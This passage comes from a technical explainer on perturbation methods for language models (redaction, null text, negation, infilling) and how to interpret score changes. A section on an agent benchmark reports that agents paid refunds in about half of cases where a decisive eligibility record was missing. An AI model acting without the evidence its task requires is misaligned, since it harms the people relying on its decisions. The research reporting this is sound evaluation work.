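| Headings, tags and field names redacted | 0.5189 |

Redacting the identifiers removed essentially all of the model's ability to tell binding cases from the rest. The peptide redaction serves as a control because it put more placeholders into the same prompts (63,674 against 50,778) but left the identifiers intact. If placeholders in general confused the model, this edit should have lowered its AUROC too.

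Peptides are an unusual choice for a control, because binding depends on the peptide and a model doing the task properly should need its sequence. A drop in AUROC could have meant either that the placeholders disturbed the model or that the model had used the peptide. AUROC held steady, so this ambiguity did not arise. The result also suggests that the model made little use of the sequence as written, although the tool results still contained other information about the peptide.

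Redacting headings, tags and field names shows why the control was necessary. This redaction made about 3.6 million replacements and reduced AUROC almost to chance, although it targeted the layout and not the identifiers. The model may have needed the field names to find the identifiers, or the number of placeholders may have disrupted it. Every answer was still validly formatted, so a format check would not have revealed the drop in performance. Liu and colleagues treat this run as a test of sensitivity and draw no conclusions from it about any one kind of text.

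They also limit what they conclude from redacting the identifiers, because redaction may remove other, correlated signals and may shift the input away from the model's training distribution. The second concern is fairly strong here, because the model had learned from thousands of prompts with a real identifier in the filename and none with a placeholder there. The peptide control shows that the model tolerates placeholders where sequences normally stand, but it does not establish that the model tolerates them in a filename.

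Still, the classifiers had already found a usable pattern in the identifiers, and the simplest explanation of all the results is that the model relied on them. This explanation applies to one model on one dataset. A model trained without identifiers might have learned to use the biological evidence, so the results do not show that the tools are useless. Giving each case another case's identifier would test the reliance more directly, because every filename would keep its normal form and a model that relied on identifiers should change its predictions to match the borrowed ones.

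## Substitution of uninformative text

Null substitution replaces the target span with uninformative text, to remove the evidence while keeping the rest of the text unchanged. The name is not standard. Researchers who attribute a model's output to parts of its input call the replacement a baseline, those who correct a model's bias towards certain answers call it a content-free input, and those who study written reasoning call it filler. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "neutral placeholder" to mean much the same. A null text is different from the null distribution in statistics, which is the spread of results expected when there is no effect.

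### Four kinds of null text

Investigators have used four kinds of text for this purpose, and the clinical note shows how far apart their results can be.

| Kind of text | What stands in place of "Her temperature is 39.4 °C." | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty value | Her temperature is N/A. | 0.58 |
| True but uninformative sentence | Her temperature was taken. | 0.70 |
| Filler of equal length | a row of dots with as many tokens as the sentence | 0.66 |
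| Typical value | Her temperature is 37.0 °C. | 0.41 |

Substituting "Her temperature was taken" lowers the probability by 0.10, while deleting the original sentence or redacting the reading lowers it by 0.18, to 0.62. All three edits withhold the same reading and none supplies another, so the 0.08 difference comes from the form of the edit. An investigator who tried only one edit would report either 0.10 or 0.18 as the effect of the reading, depending on which edit they chose.

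A normal temperature is evidence against infection, so the normal reading is not a null. It tests what the model would advise if the woman had no fever. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) measured the effect of treating every undocumented finding as normal in 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. Doing so reduced the accuracy of clinical risk scores to 91.2% and placed 8.5% of patients in too low a risk group. Most results were still correct, probably because many missing findings could not have changed the decision.

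Filler can also be ordinary prose. To control for prompt length, Du used replacement passages from other questions and screened them with a test of whether one text implies another. The matched prompts differed in length by less than 0.2 tokens on average. Such passages look far more natural in a prompt than a row of dots, but they have content of their own.

### Why no text is neutral in itself

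A sentence that withholds a fact still conveys information. "N/A" can mean that a reading is not available or that it does not apply, and "Her temperature was taken", like the redacted sentence, implies that a reading exists. In hospital records, the absence of a test is often informative. *Mind the Missing* (2025) describes a model for such records with a learned token for unmeasured laboratory values. After training, the token's numerical representation was clearly separate from those of observed values, which suggests that the model treated "not measured" as a distinct state rather than an average result. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues more generally that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes both the fact of interest and its wording.

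Whether a text is neutral also depends on what surrounds it. In one task described in *Batch Calibration* (2023), a model had to decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards "entailment", perhaps because the two strings were identical and a match between them is evidence of entailment in that task.

Irrelevant prose can do more damage. *EXCISE* (2026) reports an experiment with medical exam questions in which one added sentence hinted at a particular wrong option without changing the correct answer. Nine open-weight models lost 19 to 32 percentage points of accuracy. The added sentences were designed to mislead, so these figures overstate the effect of an ordinary filler sentence. The paper also reports that a model can classify such a sentence as irrelevant and still use it as a clue, so asking the model whether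 a proposed null text is neutral is not a reliable check.

### Content-free inputs and contextual calibration

Much of what researchers know about null texts comes from attempts to correct biased answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, followed by "N/A" in place of a third. Because "N/A" expresses no sentiment, an unbiased model would have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They traced such biases to GPT-3's tendency to favour answers that were frequent among the examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data.

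Their remedy, contextual calibration, divides the probability of each answer by the probability that the same answer gets on the content-free input:

calibrated score of answer y = p(y | x) / p(y | content-free input)

The prediction is the answer with the highest score. Suppose the model gives a review a 60% probability of being "Positive". The calibrated scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the prediction changes to "Negative". When the largest GPT-3 model sorted news stories by topic without any examples, calibration raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. On a test of whether one text implies another, also without examples, accuracy stayed at 57.8%.

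Zhao and colleagues also compared different content-free inputs. The table gives some of their results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Content-free input | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| None (no calibration) | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| A string of random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Average over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |

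They conclude that there are many good choices. This is fair for calibration, because every input in the table beat no calibration. It is less reassuring for perturbation tests, because a null that works on one task may not work on another. "abc" did well on film reviews but was the worst choice for news topics. Averaging over several inputs was among the best choices on both tasks.

Newer models also have default answers. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) reports a test of a classifier on documents containing only neutral boilerplate. On a sentiment question with three possible answers, the classifier gave the same answer for 90.7% of the documents, and a version with further training gave the same answer for all of them. With 800 tokens of boilerplate, two versions with further training were also more confident on average (0.67 and 0.83) than the original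 (0.57).

Null substitution can make decisive evidence look unimportant when the model's original answer is also its default, the answer it gives when the text is uninformative. Replacing the evidence may then leave the answer unchanged, whereas the same edit flips any other original answer. Studies should therefore report flip rates under null substitution separately for each original answer.

Calibration and perturbation also require different nulls. Calibration removes all the evidence, so an even split is the natural target. In the clinical note, perturbation replaces only the reading, and the cough and the sentence about Monday remain. A good null for the reading should therefore leave the probability of "yes" at whatever value those facts produce, which may be far from 0.50.

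### Baselines in attribution

Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a null for the whole input. Their argument for it starts from a weakness of gradients. Take a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the gradient alone suggests that x does not matter, although the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and uses the gradients all along the way:

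attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for feature i along the line

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of 1.5, the function is flat along the whole line and the attribution is 0. The attributions of all features add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines their total.

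Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero and which conveys a complete absence of signal. For recognising objects in photographs, they use a black image, which can meet both conditions because a model with hundreds of categories can give each of them a score near zero. The conditions conflict when there are only two answers, because an input that gives "yes" a probability near zero gives "no" a probability near one, and so does not convey an absence of signal.

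For text, they chose embeddings made of zeros. They acknowledge that this is not a valid text input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that the integrated gradients formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so any input value near zero gets almost no attribution however much it matters, which hides dark objects in photographs. Random noise avoids this problem, but the model has never seen such noise either.

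Researchers still have not agreed on a baseline for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four for a BERT-like model: zeros, the mask token, the padding token that fills up short inputs, and the mean of all embeddings. One solution is to train the model with the token that will serve as its baseline. The training data for the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) included a mask token many times, and its developers use that token as the baseline. Most chat models have no mask token, so they lack an equivalent baseline.

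### Filler tokens

Language models often answer better after writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues found that it raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of algebra problems from 28% to 43%. The gain might have come from the extra tokens rather than their content, because each token gives the network more computation before it answers. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths, up to the length of the longest chain of thought they had collected for the question.

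The dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks. Accuracy fell slightly on two of them, and Lanham and colleagues thought this might be because long rows of dots were outside the model's training distribution. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites the same lack of benefit for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but warns that larger models might behave differently.

Some language models now answer more accurately when given filler text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler (dots, counting sequences or the alphabet) between a question and its answer. When the task was to recall a fact and add a number to it, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On systems of equations, it raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

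Brauer and colleagues also copied DeepSeek V3's stored internal state at the dots from one system of equations to another. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases. The dots mean nothing to a reader, but the model had used their positions for computation on the problem. If dots replace a piece of evidence, the score drop may reflect both the missing information and the extra computation.

Scrambled filler sequences did about 10 points worse than orderly ones on the fact-and-addition task, and filler before the question brought no gain. An investigator can therefore reduce the problem by putting the question after the document. Some of the problem may remain, because dots inside a note could still help the model process the sentences before them, and these experiments included no such documents.

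A test can also use less filler. The test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the entire chain of thought with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. One ellipsis gives the model few tokens for hidden computation, but it makes the altered text much shorter than the original.

### Checking a candidate null

Since no wording is neutral by nature, an investigator has to test the candidates on the model and task in question. A workable procedure has four steps:

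1. Write several candidates of different kinds, and leave out any that state a value.
2. Run the model with each candidate in place of the target span.
3. Estimate the model's average answer when the fact is unknown, and see how close each candidate comes to it.
4. Report the score drops for all the candidates as a range.

For step 3, the investigator inserts a series of possible readings t, records the answer to each, and weights the answers by how likely each reading is given the rest of the note:

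average answer = sum over t of p(t | rest of note) × p(yes | note with reading t)

Suppose the possible readings are 37.0, 38.5, 39.4 and 40.2 °C, with weights of 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and the model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.41, 0.69, 0.80 and 0.83 respectively. The weighted average is 0.68. "Her temperature was taken" (0.70) and the dots (0.66) come close to this average, while "N/A" (0.58) is too low.

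The main weakness of this comparison is that its result depends on the weights. They can come from patient records or from a language model that proposes likely readings, and a different source may change which candidate is closest to the average. With weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the average falls to 0.61 and "N/A" becomes the closest of the three. A candidate may also match the average in one note by chance, so the comparison needs many notes.

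Telling the model that the temperature is unknown does not remove the need for this calculation. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) found that explicit instructions to consider missing information change the probabilities that models give in clinical tasks, so such a statement is another candidate to test. The average answer over a whole batch of inputs, one of the reference points compared in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), can reveal a default answer, but it cannot replace the calculation because it ignores the rest of this note.

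Results are easier to interpret when the uninformative text has the same form as the evidence. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes 33 cases in which a Qwen model made a claim and then received one of three messages. Evidence against the claim changed it in all 33 cases, and evidence for it changed none. An uninformative message with the same format, position and token count also changed none, so the arrival of another message cannot explain the 33 changes. With so few cases, the true rate at which the uninformative message changes claims could still be as high as 8.7% (the one-sided 95% limit).

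For the clinical note, the three candidates that state no value lower the score by 0.10, 0.14 and 0.22. The investigator should report that withholding the reading lowers the probability of an X-ray by 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the wording, and that none of the three changes the answer.

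## Negation of evidence

Negation states that the target span is false. It tests how the model answers when a temperature reading is denied, whereas a null text such as "Her temperature was taken" tests how it answers when the temperature is unknown. The results can differ widely, because someone who reads about a cough and a fever that began on Monday will expect a high temperature even if the note gives no figure.

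Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.35 when the second sentence becomes "Her temperature is not 39.4 °C." Write P for the original sentence, and f for the probability that the model gives its original answer with a particular text in the span. The effect of negation then has two parts:

f(P) − f(not P) = [f(P) − f(unknown)] + [f(unknown) − f(not P)]

0.80 − 0.35 = (0.80 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.35)

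0.45 = 0.10 + 0.35

Withholding the reading accounts for 0.10 of the drop, and denying it accounts for a further 0.35. Only the denial flips the answer. The equation holds for any middle value, so a different wording for "unknown" would change the two parts but not their sum. "N/A", for example, gives a middle value of 0.58, so the parts would be 0.22 and 0.23.

The split also depends on how likely the fact seemed without the sentence that states it. Let p be the probability of P given the rest of the note, and assume that the model's "unknown" answer is a proper average over the two possibilities:

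f(unknown) = p × f(P) + (1 − p) × f(not P)

Withholding the fact then accounts for 1 − p of the total drop, and denying it accounts for the remaining p. In the note, withholding accounts for 0.10 of the 0.45 drop, or 22%, which corresponds to p = 0.78. If the rest of the text made a fact unlikely, say p = 0.10, withholding it would account for 90% of the drop.

When the rest of the text already implies a fact, removing the target sentence that states it should therefore have a small effect, and negating that sentence should have a large one. Negation can show that the fact matters to the answer, but not that the model learned it from the target sentence, because the model may have inferred it from the other sentences.

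### What a denial leaves open

The scope of a negation (the part of the sentence it applies to) is often unclear, as each sentence of the clinical note shows.

| Negated sentence | What could still be true |
|---|---|
| She has not coughed for five days. | She has coughed for three days, or she stopped coughing five days ago |
| Her temperature is not 39.4 °C. | It is 37 °C, or it is 40 °C |
| The fever did not begin on Monday. | She has a fever that began on Sunday |

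For the clinical note, a model that interpreted "not 39.4 °C" literally should give "yes" a probability of about 0.63, the average over all other readings under the weights given earlier. This model gives 0.35, which is much closer to the 0.41 for a normal reading, so it seems to have processed the phrase as if it meant that the woman has no fever. An investigator who missed this would attribute the whole drop of 0.45 to the exact reading, when most of it comes from whether the woman has a fever.

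A clearer denial, such as "She has no fever", creates a different problem because it conflicts with the next sentence, where the fever still began on Monday. A grammar check would not detect the conflict, since each sentence is grammatical, but together they are incoherent unless the reader supposes that the fever has gone. The model might rely on either sentence, or its confidence in any answer might fall.

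The investigator can restore coherence by also changing the third sentence, perhaps to "The cough began to hurt on Monday." The score drop then measures the effect of the fever wherever the note mentions it, not just in the temperature sentence. Alternatively, the investigator can keep the contradiction and measure the effect of contradiction separately by introducing one about an irrelevant detail, such as two slightly different ages for the woman.

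Negation can also conflict with what the model learned in training. If an investigator changed the documentation passage in the example from Trinh and colleagues to say that the command does not work, a model that had already learned the command might answer as before, as if the new sentence were a mistake. This would show that the model relies more on its training than on the passage when the two conflict, but not whether it used the passage when they agreed.

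### Rewriting a text until the answer changes

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" both for a text in which one stated fact is false and for a text rewritten until the model's answer changes. In a negation test, the investigator chooses which fact to negate and observes the answer, whereas in a rewrite the investigator chooses the new answer and searches for an edit that produces it.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define such a rewrite formally as

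x′ = the text with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where f(x) is the model's chosen label for the text x and d measures how much the text has changed. In practice nobody can search all possible texts, so they used much the same check as Madsen and colleagues, in which each model makes a minimal edit meant to change its own label. The flip rate is the share of edits that succeeded.

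They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence implies another. Larger models had much higher flip rates (a correlation of 0.87 with size), and the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The larger models' edits also fell more often on words people had marked as evidence.

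Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But part of the trend in flip rates may simply reflect larger models' skill at writing texts that clearly deserve the other label. The prompt named the label that the edit should produce, and a good writer can make a favourable review unfavourable without knowing anything about the model that will classify it.

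One comparison supports some caution about judging edits by appearance. When the prompt told models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits stayed closer to the original and overlapped more with the words people had marked, but they changed the model's label less often.

A rewrite that flips the answer is weak evidence that the answer depended on any one fact in the original. If a model changes "Her temperature is 39.4 °C" to "Her temperature is 37.0 °C and her chest X-ray yesterday was clear", the answer may flip because of the added X-ray result. The investigator has to test each change separately to find out which one mattered.

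### How well models process negation

A negation test cannot work if the model ignores the word "not", as early language models often did. In *What BERT is not* (2019), Ettinger gave two sizes of BERT short sentences with the last word missing, such as "A robin is a ___". Both models always gave the correct category ("bird") a higher probability than an unrelated one. Adding "not" never reversed that order, so both models rated the false completion as more likely in every negated sentence.

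Kassner and Schütze obtained similar results in 2020. They also found that BERT gave correct completions after fine-tuning on a task about negation, according to *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023). So the model could learn to use "not", but its original training had not taught it to do so reliably.

Ettinger's results also depended on the wording. The larger BERT preferred the true completion for all of the more natural negative sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", and for none of the less natural ones. The percentages suggest each group had only about eight sentences. Ettinger thought the likely cause was how often such statements occurred in the training data, rather than naturalness itself. This is a concern for perturbation tests, because negated evidence is often phrased in ways people rarely use. For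 example, a nurse would record the woman's actual temperature rather than a temperature she does not have.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not" or "cannot". Each pair came with two answers, one right for the affirmative prompt and the other for the negated one. The models preferred the right answer for 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. For example, one model completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

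Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which negation moved the odds towards the correct answer to the negated prompt. Sensitivity was above 95% for every model, so the models did respond to negation, but often too weakly to change which answer they preferred.

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to most of the prompt in the later layers. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral 7B and from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are the best results across all the layers they tried, so they may be somewhat optimistic, but they suggest that some later parts of the network promote words associated with the topic, such as "bird" after "fly", and counteract the parts that process the negation.

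Zhou and colleagues also ran experiments on the middle layers to study how the models compute a negated phrase. In more than 80% of examples, the outputs of these layers favoured words related to the phrase's meaning, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, they suppressed words related to the original concept. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase's meaning and, to a lesser extent, suppress the original concept.

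The gap between accuracy and sensitivity is a strong reason to report score drops as well as flips in negation tests. On these prompts, counting only flips would have shown no change for about half of the pairs, although the odds nearly always moved in the right direction. Even the score drop may be too small, because the later layers pull the model back towards its original answer. The prompts were single sentences for the models to complete, so the figures may not carry over to questions about a document.

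Negation has also caused problems in realistic tasks. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made 17 kinds of small edits to existing test questions, with about 100 edits of each kind per task, and updated the correct answer wherever an edit changed it. Their instability score is the average change in correctness between the original and edited versions, in either direction, so it also rises when an edit turns a wrong answer into a right one.

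| Task | Instability under negation (%) | Average over all edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| Following instructions | 23.2 | 10.5 |
| School mathematics | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Finding names of people, places and so on | 7.4 | 8.4 |

Negation had little effect on finding names, which seldom depends on whether a sentence is affirmative. In mathematics it had by far the largest effect of any edit, with an instability of 7% for GPT-5 and 22%, 17% and 18% for the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Larger Llama models were therefore not much more stable under negation, although their instability under spelling errors fell from 10% to 2%. In general, models were less stable under fluent edits than under edits that corrupted the text.

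Otmakhova and colleagues report that models did not account for the changed premises, and they attribute this to memorisation. A model trained on a well-known problem may give the original answer even after an edit reverses one of the conditions. Some errors may instead occur because negating a condition can make a problem harder.

They also distinguish several kinds of negation. In "They were afraid of the robots", "afraid" can become "not afraid", "seldom afraid", "fearless" or "not unafraid". The choice affects a perturbation test because "seldom afraid" only partly denies the original and "not unafraid" mostly restores it. An investigator who has a language model write the negations needs to check that each one is false when the original is true.

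A semantic similarity score is a poor way to check whether an edit has reversed a sentence's meaning. *This is not correct!* describes an experiment with 20 pairs of sentences in which BERT-based measures rated sentences and their negations as highly similar. Such a score can stay high because a negated sentence shares nearly all of its words with the original.

### Withholding a record and contradicting it

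Researchers can negate evidence without using the word "not" by changing a recorded value so that it contradicts the original. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, tests whether an agent establishes the necessary facts before it acts. Before refunding a charge, for instance, the agent may have to confirm that the charge is a duplicate and still eligible for a refund.

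Lin and colleagues started with 43 cases in which the original records justified a single action. They made a version of each case in which a decisive record was unavailable. For 22 of the cases, they also made a version in which one field violated a condition for the action. They tested three agents, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, and measured how often each one took the action.

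Withholding the record lowered the probability of action by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, depending on the agent. Contradicting it lowered the probability by 54.5 to 70.0 points. Only about half of the cases had a contradicted version, so the two effects were measured on different sets of cases, and the gap between them is not a clean estimate of f(unknown) − f(not P).

In another experiment, which allows a fairer comparison, Lin and colleagues ran the DeepSeek and GLM models with a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and counted actions on the same cases under both edits. The DeepSeek agent acted in 5 of 20 cases whether the record was missing or contradictory. The GLM agent acted in 5 of 22 cases under one edit and 6 of 22 under the other. There are too few cases to rule out a moderate difference, but these results don't suggest that contradiction has the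 stronger effect.

An agent that must confirm eligibility before paying a refund should stop both when eligibility is unknown and when the customer is ineligible, so f(unknown) and f(not P) should be equal. By contrast, an unknown temperature and a normal temperature can justify different medical advice. In the refund task, a large value of f(unknown) − f(not P) would mean that the agent acts without evidence and stops only when the evidence is against acting. With their usual harnesses, the three agents acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases when the decisive record was missing.

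In 65 of the 66 cases in which an agent acted without the record, the agent had queried the tool that should have supplied the record. Lin and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had noticed before acting that the record was missing. A lower rate of action does not prove that agents correctly refused, because an agent that produced an invalid answer was also counted as not having acted.

The text that accompanies a missing record can affect an agent's decision as much as the record's absence. In a further version, the person making the request claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. The agents acted less often with this claim, even though they might have taken it as permission. The DeepSeek agent acted in 6 of 43 cases instead of 23, the GLM agent in 10 instead of 20, and the Qwen agent in 6 instead of 23. The record was unavailable in both versions,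 so f(unknown) for the DeepSeek and Qwen agents was 0.53 or 0.14, depending on what else the agent read.

### Masked and negative numbers

Aarnes and Setty (2025) also used both masking and negation in *NumPert*, a study of fact-checking. They gave models a claim containing a number, along with evidence from fact-checking sources, and asked whether the claim was true or false. They edited the number in the claim and left the evidence unchanged. Masking replaced each digit with "#". Negation put a minus sign in front of a percentage ("4%" became "-4%"). A third edit replaced the number with a random one of the same length.

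They applied these edits to true claims and then counted only "false" as correct. The table gives the range over eleven model configurations that received instructions but no examples.

| Claim | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 71.5–87.4 |
| Random number | 78.9–96.7 |
| Minus sign | 25.5–62.8 |
| Masked number | 10.6–25.8 |

The models were good at rejecting a false number in an ordinary form but often failed to reject a negative number. In their written reasoning, two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often took the minus sign for a misplaced hyphen and ignored it, which may explain the failures. That interpretation can be sensible, because many percentages, such as the share of a population, cannot be negative. The minus-sign results also come from only 51 claims, compared with 213 for the other two edits.

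The scores for masking are low mainly because of how Aarnes and Setty defined a correct answer. A claim with a hidden number is not false, since nobody can tell what it states. The models often filled the gap from the evidence and judged the completed claim true. When "true" and "false" are the only options, this is at least as reasonable as calling the masked claim false. The scoring treats "unknown" as "not P", so the masked claims cannot provide the middle term of the decomposition.

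Examples in the prompt changed how the models treated both edits. When the prompt included edited claims labeled "false", Qwen3-32B's score rose from 43.1% to 76.5% for minus signs and from 16.4% to 67.6% for masked numbers. Its accuracy on the original true claims fell from 84.4% to 79.3%, so part of the gain may come from the model answering "false" more often in general.

The success of the random numbers suggests that an investigator should usually state a false value rather than deny the true one. In the clinical note, the investigator would write "Her temperature is 37.0 °C" and change the sentence about Monday to match. However, a specific value gives the model more information than a denial does. Readings of 37.0 °C and 40.2 °C both make the original sentence false, but they move the probability of an X-ray in opposite directions. Testing a single false value therefore measures only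 the effect of that value, and estimating the effect of "not 39.4 °C" requires a weighted average over several values.

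## Replacement with natural text

Infilling fills the gap with likely wording, so the altered text reads like an ordinary one. Any single replacement is itself evidence of some kind, so investigators usually try many and average the results. For the clinical note, the procedure has three steps:

1. Hide the target span, here the reading in "Her temperature is 39.4 °C."
2. Give the rest of the note to a language model, the infiller, which proposes readings and a probability for each.
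3. Insert each reading in turn and average the answers of the model under test, weighted by those probabilities.

In symbols, with s for the target span and t for a replacement:

p(y | x without s) ≈ sum over t of p(t | x without s) × p(y | x with t in place of s)

The infiller supplies the first probability on the right and the model under test supplies the second. Averaging over an unknown quantity is called marginalization. The check on null texts used the same sum, but here a language model proposes the readings. If the infiller proposes the same four readings with the same weights, the average is 0.68 and the score drop is 0.12. When there are too many possible replacements to list, the investigator samples some and takes a plain average, which needs no weights because likely replacements come up more often in the sample.

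### Early uses in text

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, adapted the idea from research on images. They imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. With this classifier, deleting a word reveals nothing about the word's sentiment. The classifier rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and turns the answer negative, so almost every word looks important. In a negative review, the same deletions change nothing, so no word looks important.

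In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labelled the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" negative. They had BERT draw 100 replacements for "forced". The probability of "negative" stayed at 1 with "familiar", "cold" or "quiet" and fell below 0.001 with "warm", "nice" or "wonderful". The 16 most frequent replacements account for 43 of the samples, and the probability averages about 0.55 over those. None of the other explanation methods they tried gave "forced" a high score. Deleting "forced" leaves a phrase that is still clearly negative, whereas many of BERT's replacements were words of praise. The replacement score therefore measures how "forced" compares with words such as "warm", rather than what it adds to the rest of the phrase.

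Harbecke and Alt also calculate the standard deviation of the answers across replacements. For the clinical note it is 0.15, larger than the score drop of 0.12. When the deviation is large and the drop is small, replacements with opposite effects may be cancelling out in the average.

Harbecke and Alt compared their scores with those from deletion on three tasks. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one text implies another, 0.52 for film reviews and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The choice of replacement therefore matters, but these correlations cannot show which scores are more accurate. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test of explanation methods exists.

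Later in 2020, Kim, Yi and colleagues presented a version that covers BERT's whole vocabulary instead of a sample, in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. They believed they were the first to raise the out-of-distribution problem for language models, but Harbecke and Alt had made much the same argument some months earlier.

Their opening example concerns the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier gave a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing that comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" left the probability at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowered the probability to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the average. Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral received an average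 score of 0.053 from marginalization and 0.175 from replacement with zeros.

Kim and colleagues express the scores as a change in log odds:

score of s = log₂ odds(y | x) − log₂ odds(y | x without s)

where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). For the clinical note the odds fall from 4 to 2.125, so the reading scores 2 − 1.09 = 0.91.

Trying all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary takes that many runs of the classifier for each word tested. Kim and colleagues found they could skip every replacement with a probability below 0.00001. This left an average of 791 runs, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. A threshold of 0.001 reduced the number of runs to 33 and the correlation to 0.993.

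In their main test of accuracy, they replaced the highest-scoring words one after another with words sampled from BERT and recorded how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Marginalization did slightly better than replacement with zeros (0.497 against 0.528, where lower is better). The test favours marginalization because both make the same kind of replacement.

The scores also depend on the infiller. When Kim and colleagues trained their infiller, BERT, further on film reviews, the score for the word "film" in one example dropped from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier had not changed. They consider this an improvement because "film" should not affect the sentiment of a review. But an infiller trained on film reviews will often put "film" back, and the score will then be close to zero whether or not the classifier uses the word.

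### Replacements that restore the evidence

The same thing happens in the clinical note. Because the note also contains "The fever began on Monday", the infiller usually produces another high temperature. Under the weights given earlier, 80% of the replacements are 38.5 °C or above, so most of the altered notes still report a fever. The drop of 0.12 therefore measures how much the exact reading mattered and leaves out most of the fever's effect.

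How much a replacement restores depends on q, the probability that the infiller gives to the original wording:

score drop = (1 − q) × [p(y | x) − average answer over all other replacements]

In the note, q is 0.30 and the other readings average 0.63, so the drop is 0.70 × 0.17 = 0.12. If the rest of a text determines the span completely, q is 1 and the drop is 0, however heavily the model relies on the span. A better infiller makes this problem worse, because it can infer more from the surrounding text.

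An investigator can respond in several ways, and each changes what the test measures.

| Change to the procedure | Score drop | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | Knowing the exact reading, given the rest of the note |
| Reject the original reading | 0.17 | 39.4 °C against other readings, most of them also fevers |
| Reject every reading that shows a fever | 0.39 | 39.4 °C against a normal reading |
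| Hide the sentence about Monday from the infiller | 0.26 | 39.4 °C against readings typical of patients with a cough |

In the last row, the infiller is given only the cough and is assumed to weight the four readings at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Its replacements no longer leak the fever, but most of the resulting notes contradict themselves, because they report a temperature of 37.0 °C and then a fever that began on Monday.

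The investigator can also infill both sentences together, as Kim and colleagues propose for pairs of words. The infiller writes one sentence, then writes the other to agree with it. The note stays natural, and the infiller cannot recover either original sentence from the other, but the test measures the joint effect of both sentences rather than the effect of the temperature reading alone.

### True to the model or true to the data

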